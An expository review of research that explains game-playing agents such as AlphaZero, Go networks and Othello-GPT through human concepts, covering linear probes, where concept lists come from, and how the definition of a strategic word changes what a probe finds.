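# Explaining game-playing agents through human concepts, and choosing which concepts to test

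## Game-playing agents, concepts and probes

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go. The strongest agents have been better than any human player for years, but they now choose moves using neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone why an agent chose a move. One line of research tries to explain such agents in terms that human players already use. For example, a chess player might say that White stands better because of a safer king or a pair of bishops. Researchers look for something inside the network that corresponds to one of these concepts, then check whether it affects the move. Most of this work is on chess, with smaller literatures on Go, Hex, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

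Explaining game-playing agents is a fairly new problem, because older agents were easy to interpret. A board-game program usually combines a search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation, which scores each position the search reaches. Engineers used to write the evaluation by hand. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) describes the classical evaluation of the chess engine Stockfish as a sum of thirteen scores, including material (the value of the pieces on the board), king safety, and mobility (roughly, how many safe squares the pieces can reach). People could see why the engine rated a position highly by checking which scores were high. Later versions of Stockfish replaced the sum with a neural network and play much better as a result. Stockfish 18, which *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered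 Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) calls the strongest engine of its time, runs its network on millions of positions per second and outputs a preferred move and a score, without any chess concepts to explain them.

### From the board to a move

This research centres on AlphaZero, an agent from the AI company DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied one learning algorithm to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate network for each game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained a chess network of the same kind to look for human concepts inside it. AlphaZero chooses a move in four steps.

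1. The board goes in as numbers. In chess the input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8 like the board. One grid has a 1 on every square where the side to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else, another does the same for the opponent's knights, and so on. The stack covers the current position and the seven before it, and a few extra grids record facts such as castling rights.
2. The input passes through 20 layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to what it received: $z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)$, where $z_d$ is the list of numbers at depth $d$ and $f_d$ is the layer's learned computation. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations. There are 16,384 of them per layer, according to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the longer preprint of the McGrath study. Every position produces its own set.
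3. Two outputs come from the last layer. The policy, $p$, gives each possible move a probability. The value, $v$, is a single estimate of how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win).
4. A search uses both outputs. AlphaZero's method is Monte Carlo tree search: the program repeatedly follows a line of moves out from the current position, preferring moves with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When a line arrives at a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the averages along the line. During training each move gets 800 of these passes. In a match the agent then plays the move with the most visits.

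The training data come from the agent's games against itself. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and the rules of the game, so its first games are close to random play. Every position in a finished game supplies two targets: the proportion of visits the search gave to each move, $\pi$, and the game's result, $r$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

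$$(r - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the value predicts the result poorly, the second grows when the policy differs from the search's move probabilities, and the third, scaled by a constant $c$, keeps the parameters from becoming large. The search usually finds better moves than the raw policy does, so training the policy to match the search usually improves it. A better network then improves the search. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 44 million chess games, without using any human games. AlphaZero overtook the Stockfish of the day after four hours of training, though with thousands of specialised chips generating the games, and it lost no games in a 100-game match against Stockfish.

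McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's network without its search. The policy's most probable move is often, but not always, the move AlphaZero would play after searching, so an explanation of the network covers only part of the agent.

### Concepts as functions

In this literature a concept is a property of a position, or of a sequence of moves, that can take a value. McGrath and colleagues use a very plain definition: a concept is any function that a person specifies from positions to numbers. Their example is the bishop pair. Each side starts a chess game with one bishop on light squares and one on dark squares, and players generally count it as an advantage to keep both. For a position $x$:

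$$c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the side to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule is the concept function, and a computer can apply it to any position in a fraction of a second. Some concepts have numerical values. The difference in the number of pawns is a whole number, and an engine's mobility score can be fractional. Press and Golubev use only yes-or-no concepts and write each one as a short Python function that takes a board and returns True or False.

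Researchers can also define a concept by collecting positions in which it is present, usually with others in which it is absent. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, represent a concept as a vector $v_c$, a direction in a layer's activations $z$. When they have labelled examples, they can require that $v_c \cdot z \geq 0$ for every position where the concept is present. Defining concepts by example is useful for ideas that a strong player recognises but cannot state as a rule. However, the examples may have more than one thing in common. If the side with the two bishops is also a pawn ahead in every example, the collection defines "a pawn ahead" just as well as it defines the bishop pair.

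### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept's value from the activations of one layer. The network itself stays frozen. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\text{prediction} = w \cdot z + b$$

Take an imaginary layer with only three activations, and let the concept be the side to move's lead in pawns. For some position the activations are $z = (2, 7, 0.5)$. The probe has weights $w = (1.5, 0, -2)$ and constant $b = 0.5$. Its prediction is

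$$1.5 \times 2 + 0 \times 7 - 2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5$$

If the true lead is two pawns, the probe's estimate of 2.5 is off by half a pawn. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to minimize the average squared error over many positions. For a yes-or-no concept, another function then converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. It would turn 2.5 into about 0.92, which is interpreted as a 92% probability that the concept is present.

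The real probes differ from the toy example mainly in size. McGrath and colleagues typically trained each probe on about 100,000 positions and tested it on positions not used in training. They also added a penalty on large weights, which pushes many weights to zero, like the second weight in the toy example. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer.

A linear probe is useful because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. A more powerful model might work out the bishop pair from any activations that still encoded the board, so its success would reveal little about the network. When a linear probe does well on a concept that it could not have predicted from the raw input, the network's own layers have done most of the computation. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that even this result is a correlation. It shows that the concept's value is available in the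 activations, but not whether the agent's moves depend on it.

### Why human concepts

The plainest reason to explain a game-playing agent through human concepts is that people can understand the explanation. If a network prefers a move because it exposes the black king, a player can check that reason, argue with it and perhaps learn from it, which they can't do if told only that activation 9,041 is high. According to the 2021 preprint of the McGrath study, if strong networks represented nothing resembling human concepts, even a faithful explanation of their decisions would be hard for people to follow.

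Human concepts are also convenient, at least in chess, because the scores in Stockfish's old evaluation are ready-made concept functions. McGrath and colleagues used these scores and wrote 116 more concept functions.

Game-playing agents can also help show whether human concepts arise without human teaching. Researchers had already found recognisable concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks learned from pictures people had labelled and text people had written, so the concepts could have come from the data. That explanation doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls it an "ideal independent test". Maia-2, by contrast, is a chess network trained to predict the moves of human players at a given skill level. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues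 (2026) probed it for 172 yes-or-no concepts. Finding human concepts in Maia-2 is much less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero, where McGrath and colleagues found many.

The claim that AlphaZero learns human concepts without human teaching needs a small qualification, because its input already sorts the pieces by type and owner. This makes counting pawns almost trivial, but the input contains nothing similarly close to king safety. A probe's success on concepts like king safety is therefore much stronger evidence that training produced them.

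### Why board games

Jiao and colleagues find chess appealing because ratings measure a player's skill, engines grade each move, and a fixed rule determines whether a piece is under threat. With language, by comparison, it is hard to say how proficient a writer is or to list what the writer had to know to give a particular answer.

Schut and colleagues add that people have been developing chess knowledge for a very long time, so the limits of what humans know about the game are fairly clear. Data are also easy to obtain. McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive, and a program computed the concept values for the positions in them, so no one had to label positions by hand.

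The Elo rating measures playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A win scores one point and a draw scores half. The rating regulations of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2023) convert a lead of 75 rating points to an expected score of 0.60 per game. Over ten games that is six points, which could come from six wins and four losses or from two wins and eight draws. Only rating differences are meaningful, and only among players rated in the same pool of opponents. Stockfish's switch to a neural network immediately raised its rating by about 80 points, so its expected score against the previous version was about six points in ten games. Researchers can use Elo ratings to measure how much a change inside an agent strengthens or weakens its play.

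Not every game has these advantages. Go has a human theory as rich as that of chess, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist managed to write successful heuristics for it, and strong programs had to learn from human games or self-play. Researchers therefore had no equivalent of Stockfish's thirteen scores to borrow. Chess probably dominates this research partly because programmers had already turned so much of its vocabulary into code.

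### The limit of a chosen list

A probe tests only the concept that a researcher has chosen. The score from a bishop-pair probe, whether high or low, gives no information about what else the layer's 16,384 activations represent. McGrath and colleagues faced this limitation when they tested a long list of concepts. For many of them, probe accuracy rose through the early layers and then stopped improving, typically after about the tenth of the 20. They suggested that the network might be selecting its move in the remaining layers or computing features outside their concept set, but their probes could not distinguish between these explanations.

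Schut and colleagues object more generally that studying AlphaZero this way means viewing it in terms of what humans already know. A longer list of concepts would help only if someone thought of the right ones to add. Even a perfect score on every listed concept would not show how much of the agent's play those concepts explain.

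## Where the concepts to be tested come from

Researchers usually borrow their list of concepts from an old chess engine, a strategy guide, comments on games, a set of test positions or a catalogue of game features. People made these sources for other purposes, such as winning games or teaching beginners, and those purposes affect which concepts end up on the list.

### The scores of a hand-written engine

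The best-known list of chess concepts comes from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine that still had a hand-written evaluation. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* takes thirteen scores from it: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and the total. The paper also uses 116 custom concepts, which cover more specific features of a position.

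| Concept | Origin | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | Stockfish 8 | How the two sides' piece counts compare, type by type, with a bonus for a pair of bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| King safety | Stockfish 8 | Number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the king's pawn shelter, and similar factors |
| Threats | Stockfish 8 | Undefended pieces, pawns that can safely advance to attack a bigger piece, and similar factors |
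| Space | Stockfish 8 | Safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, ranks 2 to 4 |
| Passed pawns | Stockfish 8 | A bonus for pawns that no opposing pawn can stop, larger the closer they are to promotion |
| Fork | Custom | Whether an unpinned piece attacks two more valuable pieces at once |
| Pin | Custom | Whether a piece stands pinned to its own king |
| Contested open file | Custom | Whether both sides have a rook or queen on the same open file |
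| Mate threat | Custom | Whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if the side to move passed |

Many of the Stockfish scores have separate values for White, for Black and for the difference between them. Each also has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a mix of the two weighted by how far the game has gone. Thirteen scores become 93 concepts when every version is counted separately. Most concepts in the custom list also have one version for each side, and 24 of the list's concepts concern captures on just eight squares. The 209 concepts therefore come from only about fifty definitions.

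Engine scores are useful concepts to test because the code exists and gives an exact value for any position. Programmers kept each score because it made the engine play better. McGrath and colleagues chose version 8 because chess writers had already published many observations about how its play differs from AlphaZero's. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, chose the same version for the same reason when they studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained by AlphaZero's method. They call the scores "proxies" because nobody knows how the network itself represents something like safety.

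The choice is still arbitrary, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would have given different values, and no grandmaster judges positions exactly as Stockfish does. The number of scores also varies. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess engine that learned its own evaluation, divides the Stockfish evaluation of the time into nine parts.

A less obvious bias comes from the engine's search. An engine's evaluation only has to cover what its search doesn't. Stockfish searches deeper when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the queen. McGrath and colleagues found this difference in the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In twelve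 of these positions, the prediction favored White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. A list made only of Stockfish scores would have no concept for this, though the custom list includes one for being able to capture the queen.

What went into engines also depended on how hard it was to program. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), writing an evaluation by hand was tedious trial and error, and it is very hard to put human understanding of chess into a formula. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, even built a feature for "potentially open files" into their chips, but most of the ideas grandmasters use were never turned into features.

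### Strategy guides

Concepts for Hex can come from strategy guides, since the game has no famous hand-written engine to borrow from. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and the first to build a chain between their two edges wins. Guides teach templates, which are patterns of cells whose consequences players have worked out. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player takes the other and the pieces connect. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, took nine such concepts from guides by Matthew Seymour and David King to study an AlphaZero agent.

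Unlike an engine score, a guide describes both what a concept looks like and what to do about it. This makes it much easier to build positions that require an agent to apply the concept. Guides also cover what to avoid, such as playing in a dead cell, which can't affect the result no matter who fills it.

However, a guide's author chooses concepts for teaching. In *Hex*, Seymour includes one fifth-row template that is too large to be much of a threat, mainly because its tactics are useful elsewhere. The nine concepts in the study are also a small sample of what players know. The web page *Hex templates* combines templates from Seymour, King and the HexWiki site with others that players have suggested. Concepts for new players are a sensible place to start, but a very strong agent may rely on patterns that beginners never see.

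### Comments on Go games

Unlike guides, commentators apply concepts to particular positions. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used such comments because they lacked a hand-written Go evaluation. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a site where members submitted games and stronger volunteers reviewed them move by move. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

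They labelled the positions in two ways. For the first, they took a list of Go terms from the web and kept the 30 that appeared most often in the comments, including *ko* (a repeating capture), *atari* (a threat to capture) and *sente* (the initiative). They then marked each position yes or no for each word, depending on whether its comment contained the word. For comparison, they added 60 control words, such as "the", "looking" and "fine".

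For the second set of labels they ignored the comments and wrote rules that check the board for four patterns:

- A wall is a connected row or column of at least four stones of one colour.
- An eye is a connected group of empty points that stones of one colour completely surround.
- A cut is a move that stops the opponent from joining two separate groups on the next turn. The stone must also have at least two liberties (adjacent empty points), so that the opponent can't capture it at once.
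- A ladder move rescues a group that has one liberty left and gives it exactly two. It starts or continues a chase that can run across the whole board.

Tomlin and colleagues then trained linear probes on every layer of two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and reached a rating of about 1900 on a Go server. The other was ELF OpenGo, which learned by reinforcement learning, much like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

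The probes were far better at predicting board patterns than keywords. The average AUC for the patterns was 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, against 0.68 and 0.70 for the keywords. Part of the gap comes from the choice of concepts, but some terms appear on both lists. As a keyword, "wall" scored 0.70 and 0.74, and "cut" scored 0.64 and 0.65. Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to predict, and the imitation network often misplayed them.

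In both networks, probes read the board patterns best from early layers and the keywords best from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that written comments capture abstract ideas that are hard to describe with rules, and that the later layers encode something similar. This is plausible, but comments also reflect what the reviewer thought was worth mentioning. A wall can be on the board for a hundred moves and come up in the comments only when it affects the next move. A network settles on a move in its later layers, so keyword probes there may partly predict whether a concept is relevant to that move instead of whether it is present on the board.

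The labels are noisy. Reviewers often mention things that never happened in the game. They also leave out common structures such as atari and eyes because everyone involved can see them, so a comment without the word "eye" is poor evidence that there is no eye.

Some of the high scores may also have simple explanations. The best keywords were *pincer* (an attack on a stone that approaches a corner) at 0.91 in both networks, *joseki* (standard local sequences) at 0.87, and *fuseki* (the opening) at 0.85 and 0.84. A probe could probably do well on *fuseki* by detecting that the board is nearly empty. Keywords scored higher than control words overall, by a margin very unlikely to be chance. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms, probably because it tends to occur alongside certain Go concepts.

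Commentary lets researchers test concepts that are too vague to define with rules. Tomlin and colleagues didn't try to write rules for sente or influence for this reason, but they could still test the words. Both scored modestly, with 0.63 and 0.66 for sente and 0.72 and 0.74 for influence.

### Test positions sorted by theme

Chess programmers have their own sets of positions for testing whether an engine finds the right plan. The Strategic Test Suite, which Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan began around 2008, has 1,500 positions, 100 for each of fifteen themes. The themes include knight outposts, open files and diagonals, undermining, and the choice between bishop and knight. Each position has a best move worth ten points and usually some alternatives worth fewer.

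Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used six of these themes to probe a chess network that plays without search. They left out themes that overlapped or were specific to the endgame. To test whether the results depended on familiar positions, they also had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. One kind of probe recognised knight outposts with 84% accuracy in ordinary chess and 72% in Chess960. Its accuracy for centre control fell less, from 77% to 73%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to patterns the network had memorised. It could also come from the probes, if they had learned something peculiar to the suite's positions.

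Test suites are useful because strong players have picked clear examples and attached a recommended move to each. But a theme is narrower than its name suggests, and it usually describes what the side to move should do. Swaminathan (2010), in *STS (v12.0)*, defines the "Center Control" positions as ones where the plan is to post a piece in the centre, with no pawn moves. Most chess players would say that pawns control the centre too, but the suite covers pawn control under a separate theme. A position where White already dominates the centre and should now attack the king wouldn't fit either theme.

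The recommended moves are also dated. In the release thread, *Strategic Test Suite (STS) v1.0 is available for testing*, one of the suite's creators wrote that it best suited engines rated from 1500 to 2700. In *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, jomega later gave Stockfish 14 three seconds per position, and it did not choose the listed best move in 220 of the 1,500 positions. Some of these may be Stockfish's mistakes, but it is much stronger than the engines the suite was meant for, so a fair number of the listed moves are probably not best.

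### A catalogue for all board games

All of these lists cover a single game. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) aims to describe board games in general using Ludii, a system that represents each game as a combination of small units such as rolling a die or hopping over a piece. Version 1.2.0 of Ludii has 428 concepts, with names as close as possible to the terms players and designers use. The concepts fall into seven categories: properties, equipment, rules, mathematics, metrics, visual style and implementation.

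Ludii computes concepts in two ways. A compilation concept, such as the number of players or whether a game involves chance, follows from the game's description alone, so Ludii can compute it almost immediately. A playout concept, such as how long games last or how often something happens in them, requires playing complete games. Piette and colleagues ran 10,000 random playouts of each game. In Havannah, a connection game on hexagons, 73% of the playouts ended with a player completing a loop and 27% with a player connecting regions of the board.

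Piette and colleagues point out that these percentages depend on who is playing, and skilled players would probably produce very different ones. That could be useful for explaining an agent. If researchers let the agent play both sides instead of using random moves, the change in the percentages would roughly describe its style. Piette and colleagues propose a more detailed analysis as future work, looking for correlations between the concepts present in a position and the concepts that the agent's move triggers.

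The catalogue's breadth makes it a weak source for probing a single game. Most compilation concepts have the same value in every position of a game. Go, for example, always has a square board and two players, so a probe would have nothing to learn. Concepts that attach to individual moves, such as captures, do vary, but they are much simpler than king safety or influence. Ludii is better suited to studying why one kind of agent does well in some games and badly in others.

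### Choosing a first list

All these sources record what somebody found worth naming. Commentators skip what every player can see, guide writers prefer what is instructive, and engine programmers kept what won games. Language models that propose concepts have learned their chess vocabulary from the same kinds of writing. Most of the lists also favour what was easy to program. Swaminathan describes the centre control positions as a test of initiative, for instance, but no concept called initiative appears among the 209 used for AlphaZero. Concepts taken from comments don't have to be programmed, but comments are noisy, as Tomlin and colleagues found. Using more than one source therefore helps, though it can't add an idea that no player has put into words. McGrath and colleagues describe their own long list as "merely a starting point".

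A good first list includes both simple and complex concepts. Probes could predict a simple piece count from the raw input and from every layer of AlphaZero's network, even before training. Such a concept is useful for checking that the method works, but predicting it accurately gives no evidence of learning. Harder concepts can provide that evidence, but a probe's failure to predict them is difficult to interpret. Probe accuracy on the Stockfish threats score was fairly low, which might mean that the network doesn't compute threats or that it values them differently. Two narrower concepts, the ability to capture a queen and the mate threat, were easy to predict, so the network evidently does compute at least some threats. For this reason, it helps to test the parts of a composite concept as well as the whole.

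Each concept also needs enough positive examples. For each yes-or-no concept, McGrath and colleagues used as many positions with the concept as without it, so their full training set of 100,000 positions required 50,000 positives. If a concept appears in one position in 200, finding that many takes ten million positions, and 100,000 games of 80 positions each contain only eight million. Their rarest concept had a training set of 50,363 positions. Themed test suites are much smaller. Lomasov and colleagues had 100 positives per theme, far fewer than the 1,024 activations that each linear probe could use, so a probe could easily fit accidents of the sample. Researchers can generate positions instead. For Hex, Lovering and colleagues placed templates on empty boards and scattered other pieces around them, but these boards may look unlike real games.

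Concepts that nearly always occur together are also a problem because a probe for one will appear to find the other. Partly for this reason, Lomasov and colleagues removed overlapping themes, leaving only six.

Finally, the list should include some concepts that the researcher expects to matter and some that should not. Tomlin used control words as concepts that should not matter, and McGrath and colleagues trained probes on random numbers for the same purpose. Random numbers are an easy control to pass, however, because nothing in the position predicts them. Real but unimportant features are a harder control, as the results for the word "opponents" showed in Go. It also helps to write down expectations before running the probes, since almost any result can look sensible afterwards. For example, Stockfish's programmers gave imbalance its own score, so a researcher would reasonably expect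 it to matter to a strong agent. But when McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from six Stockfish scores, imbalance contributed almost nothing.

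## Turning a strategic word into something measurable

A probe needs a value for every position, so someone has to write a rule that turns a word like "aggression" into a number or label. Most strategic words allow several reasonable rules. The two positions below, invented for illustration, show how much the choice matters. Letters name the board's columns (files), and numbers name its rows (ranks), counted from White's side. It is White's turn in both positions.

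| Position | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| A | King g1, queen h4, rook d1, bishop d3, knight g5, pawns b2, d4, f2, g2, h2 | King g8, queen d8, rook f8, knight f6, pawns a7, b7, c6, d5, e6, f7, g7, h7 |
| B | King b1, queen d2, rook h1, bishop e2, knight f3, pawns a2, b2, c2, g5, h5 | King g8, queen c7, rook f8, bishop e7, knight c6, pawns a7, f7, g7, h7 |

### Material

Measuring material advantage is nearly a matter of counting pieces. The custom list in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. In position A, White has $9+5+3+3+5=25$ points and Black has $9+5+3+8=25$, so the difference is 0. In B, White has 25 and Black has 24, so White is ahead by 1.

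Stockfish 8's material score is more complicated, because its piece values change as the game goes on and it adds terms that depend on the position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bishop is worth 3.4 in the middlegame and 3.6 in the endgame, and a pawn is worth 0.8 and 1.0. In position A, White has an extra bishop and Black has three extra pawns, which gives White $3.4-2.4=1.0$ by middlegame values and $3.6-3.0=0.6$ by endgame values. In position B, White's extra pawn gives 0.8 by middlegame values and 1.0 by endgame values.

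If $w$ is the middlegame weight in Stockfish's mix of middlegame and endgame values, A scores $0.6+0.4w$ and B scores $1.0-0.2w$. White's advantage is larger in A when $w$ is above two-thirds, although by the simple count it is always larger in B. A bonus of 0.3 for the knight on g5 would lower this threshold to one-sixth.

### Aggression

One measure of aggression, also on the AlphaZero list, is the number of squares next to the enemy king that a side attacks. Black's king has five neighbouring squares in both positions. In A, White's knight attacks f7, and the knight, bishop and queen all attack h7, so the value is 2. In B, White attacks none of the five.

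Another measure is the number of pawns on the fifth rank or beyond, which is 0 in A and 2 in B. White is therefore more aggressive in A by the first measure but in B by the second. A chess player would probably call both positions aggressive, because A is an attack with pieces and B is a pawn storm.

A third measure counts the captures White could make immediately. There are five in A (the knight can take on e6, f7 or h7, and the bishop and queen can each take on h7) and none in B. This result agrees with the count of attacked squares, but a quiet position with many routine exchanges would also score highly.

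Sacrificed material is also a natural sign of aggression, but measuring it takes more than one position. The board in A doesn't show whether White gave up the three pawns on purpose.

### Compactness

The AlphaZero list has no concept called compactness, but it includes the number of pawn islands. An island is a group of pawns on neighbouring files, separated from the side's other pawns by at least one file. White has three islands in A (b, d and f–h) and two in B (a–c and g–h), so B is more compact. B also has more connected pawns, meaning pawns with a friendly pawn directly beside them or diagonally next to them.

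Compactness could also mean that the pawns are close together. The distance between two squares can be the number of moves a king would need to get from one to the other. White's five pawns make ten pairs, whose distances add up to 30 in A and 38 in B. The averages are 3.0 and 3.8, so A is now more compact. If we do the same calculation for White's king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, B is more compact again.

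| Measure for White | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple material count, White minus Black | 0 | 1 |
| Attacked squares next to Black's king | 2 | 0 |
| Pawns on the fifth rank or beyond | 0 | 2 |
| Captures available | 5 | 0 |
| Pawn islands (fewer is more compact) | 3 | 2 |
| Connected pawns, out of five | 3 | 5 |
| Average distance between pawns | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Average distance between the other pieces | 3.1 | 2.8 |

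None of these definitions is wrong, but they describe different concepts. If a probe finds pawn islands in a network, that is not evidence that the network also encodes how far apart the pawns are. If a paper reports "compactness" without stating the rule used to measure it, readers can't tell which concept the probe found.

### Choices in writing a definition

*Yes-or-no or graded.* A graded concept keeps more information than a yes-or-no one, which needs a cut-off. The AlphaZero list often includes both versions, such as whether a side has a passed pawn and how many it has. Researchers can also start with a graded score and keep only the extremes. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of their 2025 study, takes the top 2.5% of positions by a concept's score as its typical examples. This gives clear examples but leaves out the borderline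 positions, where a definition is most likely to go wrong.

An attack on the king can be measured by one side's score or by the difference between the two sides' scores. Suppose White attacks three squares near Black's king and Black attacks four near White's. White's raw score is 3, which is high, but the difference is −1. The raw score is suited to testing whether White is attacking, and the difference to testing whose attack is further along.

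The choice can also change what a probe finds. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, each side's simple material count was easy to predict from the start, but the difference between the two counts became predictable only after training. This is probably because the penalty on large weights stops a probe from using every piece on every square, so the probe needs layers that have already combined them.

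A concept can describe the whole board or a single square. The number of attacked squares in A is 2, but this value doesn't show that they are f7 and h7. The capture concepts on the AlphaZero list avoid this by naming the square. A whole-board concept can also be harder for a probe to read. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives a hypothetical case in which a network marks a capturable queen with a positive activation at the queen's own square. A probe that can use only a few activations might pick the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest. It would then score badly even though the network contains all the information.

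Schut and colleagues call a concept static if it can be found in a single position and dynamic if it requires a sequence of positions. In their example of a car, being on the motorway is static and accelerating is dynamic. The chess concept of space is static.

Position A shows why a sacrifice is dynamic. Suppose White's bishop takes the pawn on h7, which raises White's material lead from 0 to +1. If Black's knight takes the bishop, the lead falls to −2. White's queen then takes the knight, which gives checkmate and returns the lead to +1. Between the position before the bishop's move and the position after Black's reply, White has sacrificed two points, but one move later White has gained one. The definition of a sacrifice therefore has to specify how many moves to count.

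Some labels that look static depend on the game as well as the position. For example, the AlphaZero list includes whether a capture on a given square "happens next move" according to the game record. Two players could reach the same position and make different moves, which would give it different labels. A dynamic concept can also describe what a plan avoids, such as losing a piece. Schut and colleagues allow for both kinds when they extract concepts from AlphaZero's search.

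A strategic word can describe a player as well as a position. People call some players aggressive, for example, and chess programmers have tried to measure this in engines. The engine tester Stefan Pohl measures it by combining how often an engine sacrifices material, how often it wins quickly and how often it accepts unnecessary draws. In one of his tests, version 1.0 of the engine Revenge sacrificed material in 31.18% of its wins, while version 3.0 did so in 13.18%.

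Quisinsky objected in *Experimental testrun of Revenge 1.0, testing my EAS-tool* that a score should also count lost games. An engine might win 500 games quickly against opponents of its own strength and lose none, then win 100 and lose 100 against stronger ones. Another tester, Werewolf (2024), defined aggression in *Aggression Test* as a tendency to attack the enemy king and got very different results from Pohl's.

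A score like this describes the agent instead of the position, so it is more useful for comparing agents, or versions of one agent during training, than for probing.

### Mine and theirs in Othello

The point of view used to define a concept also matters, and an experiment on Othello shows that the wrong one can hide the concept almost completely. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

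In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, without ever seeing a board or trying to win. They trained probes to predict from each layer's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not linearly.

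Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes trained with the new labels were 90.9% accurate on the network's initial activations and reached 99.6% in later layers. Probes trained with the old labels stayed at about 75%.

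A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black exactly when $m \times s = 1$. Suppose a linear probe has only $m$ and $s$ to work with, and computes $am + bs + c$. For the two cases where the disc is black, the sum has to be positive:

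$$a+b+c>0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a-b+c>0$$

Adding these gives $c>0$. The same steps for the two cases where the disc is white give $c<0$, so no choice of weights works. A network could therefore perfectly store a disc's owner and the player to move, and a linear probe for the disc's colour would still fail. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying the two.

It also makes sense for Othello-GPT to track each disc's owner because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's. Chess researchers avoided the problem because AlphaZero's input already shows the board from the mover's side. The AlphaZero concept list therefore uses "mine" and "opponent" instead of White and Black.

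Later work supports the new labels and makes the old result look even weaker. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how accurately one could guess the board from who placed each disc, ignoring all flips. This guess is 80% accurate for black, white and empty, while the linear probe on Othello-GPT reached only 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For "mine" and "theirs", the same kind of guess is 81% accurate and the linear probe 99%. Garg also found that a nonlinear probe for black and white closed only 45% of the gap between the guess and perfect accuracy, a much weaker result than Li and colleagues reported.

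*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether a layer of the model had more than one linear representation of the board. It trained a probe with 99.4% accuracy, removed the directions that probe used from the activations, and trained another. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than chance, so the layer had no other linear representation of the board.

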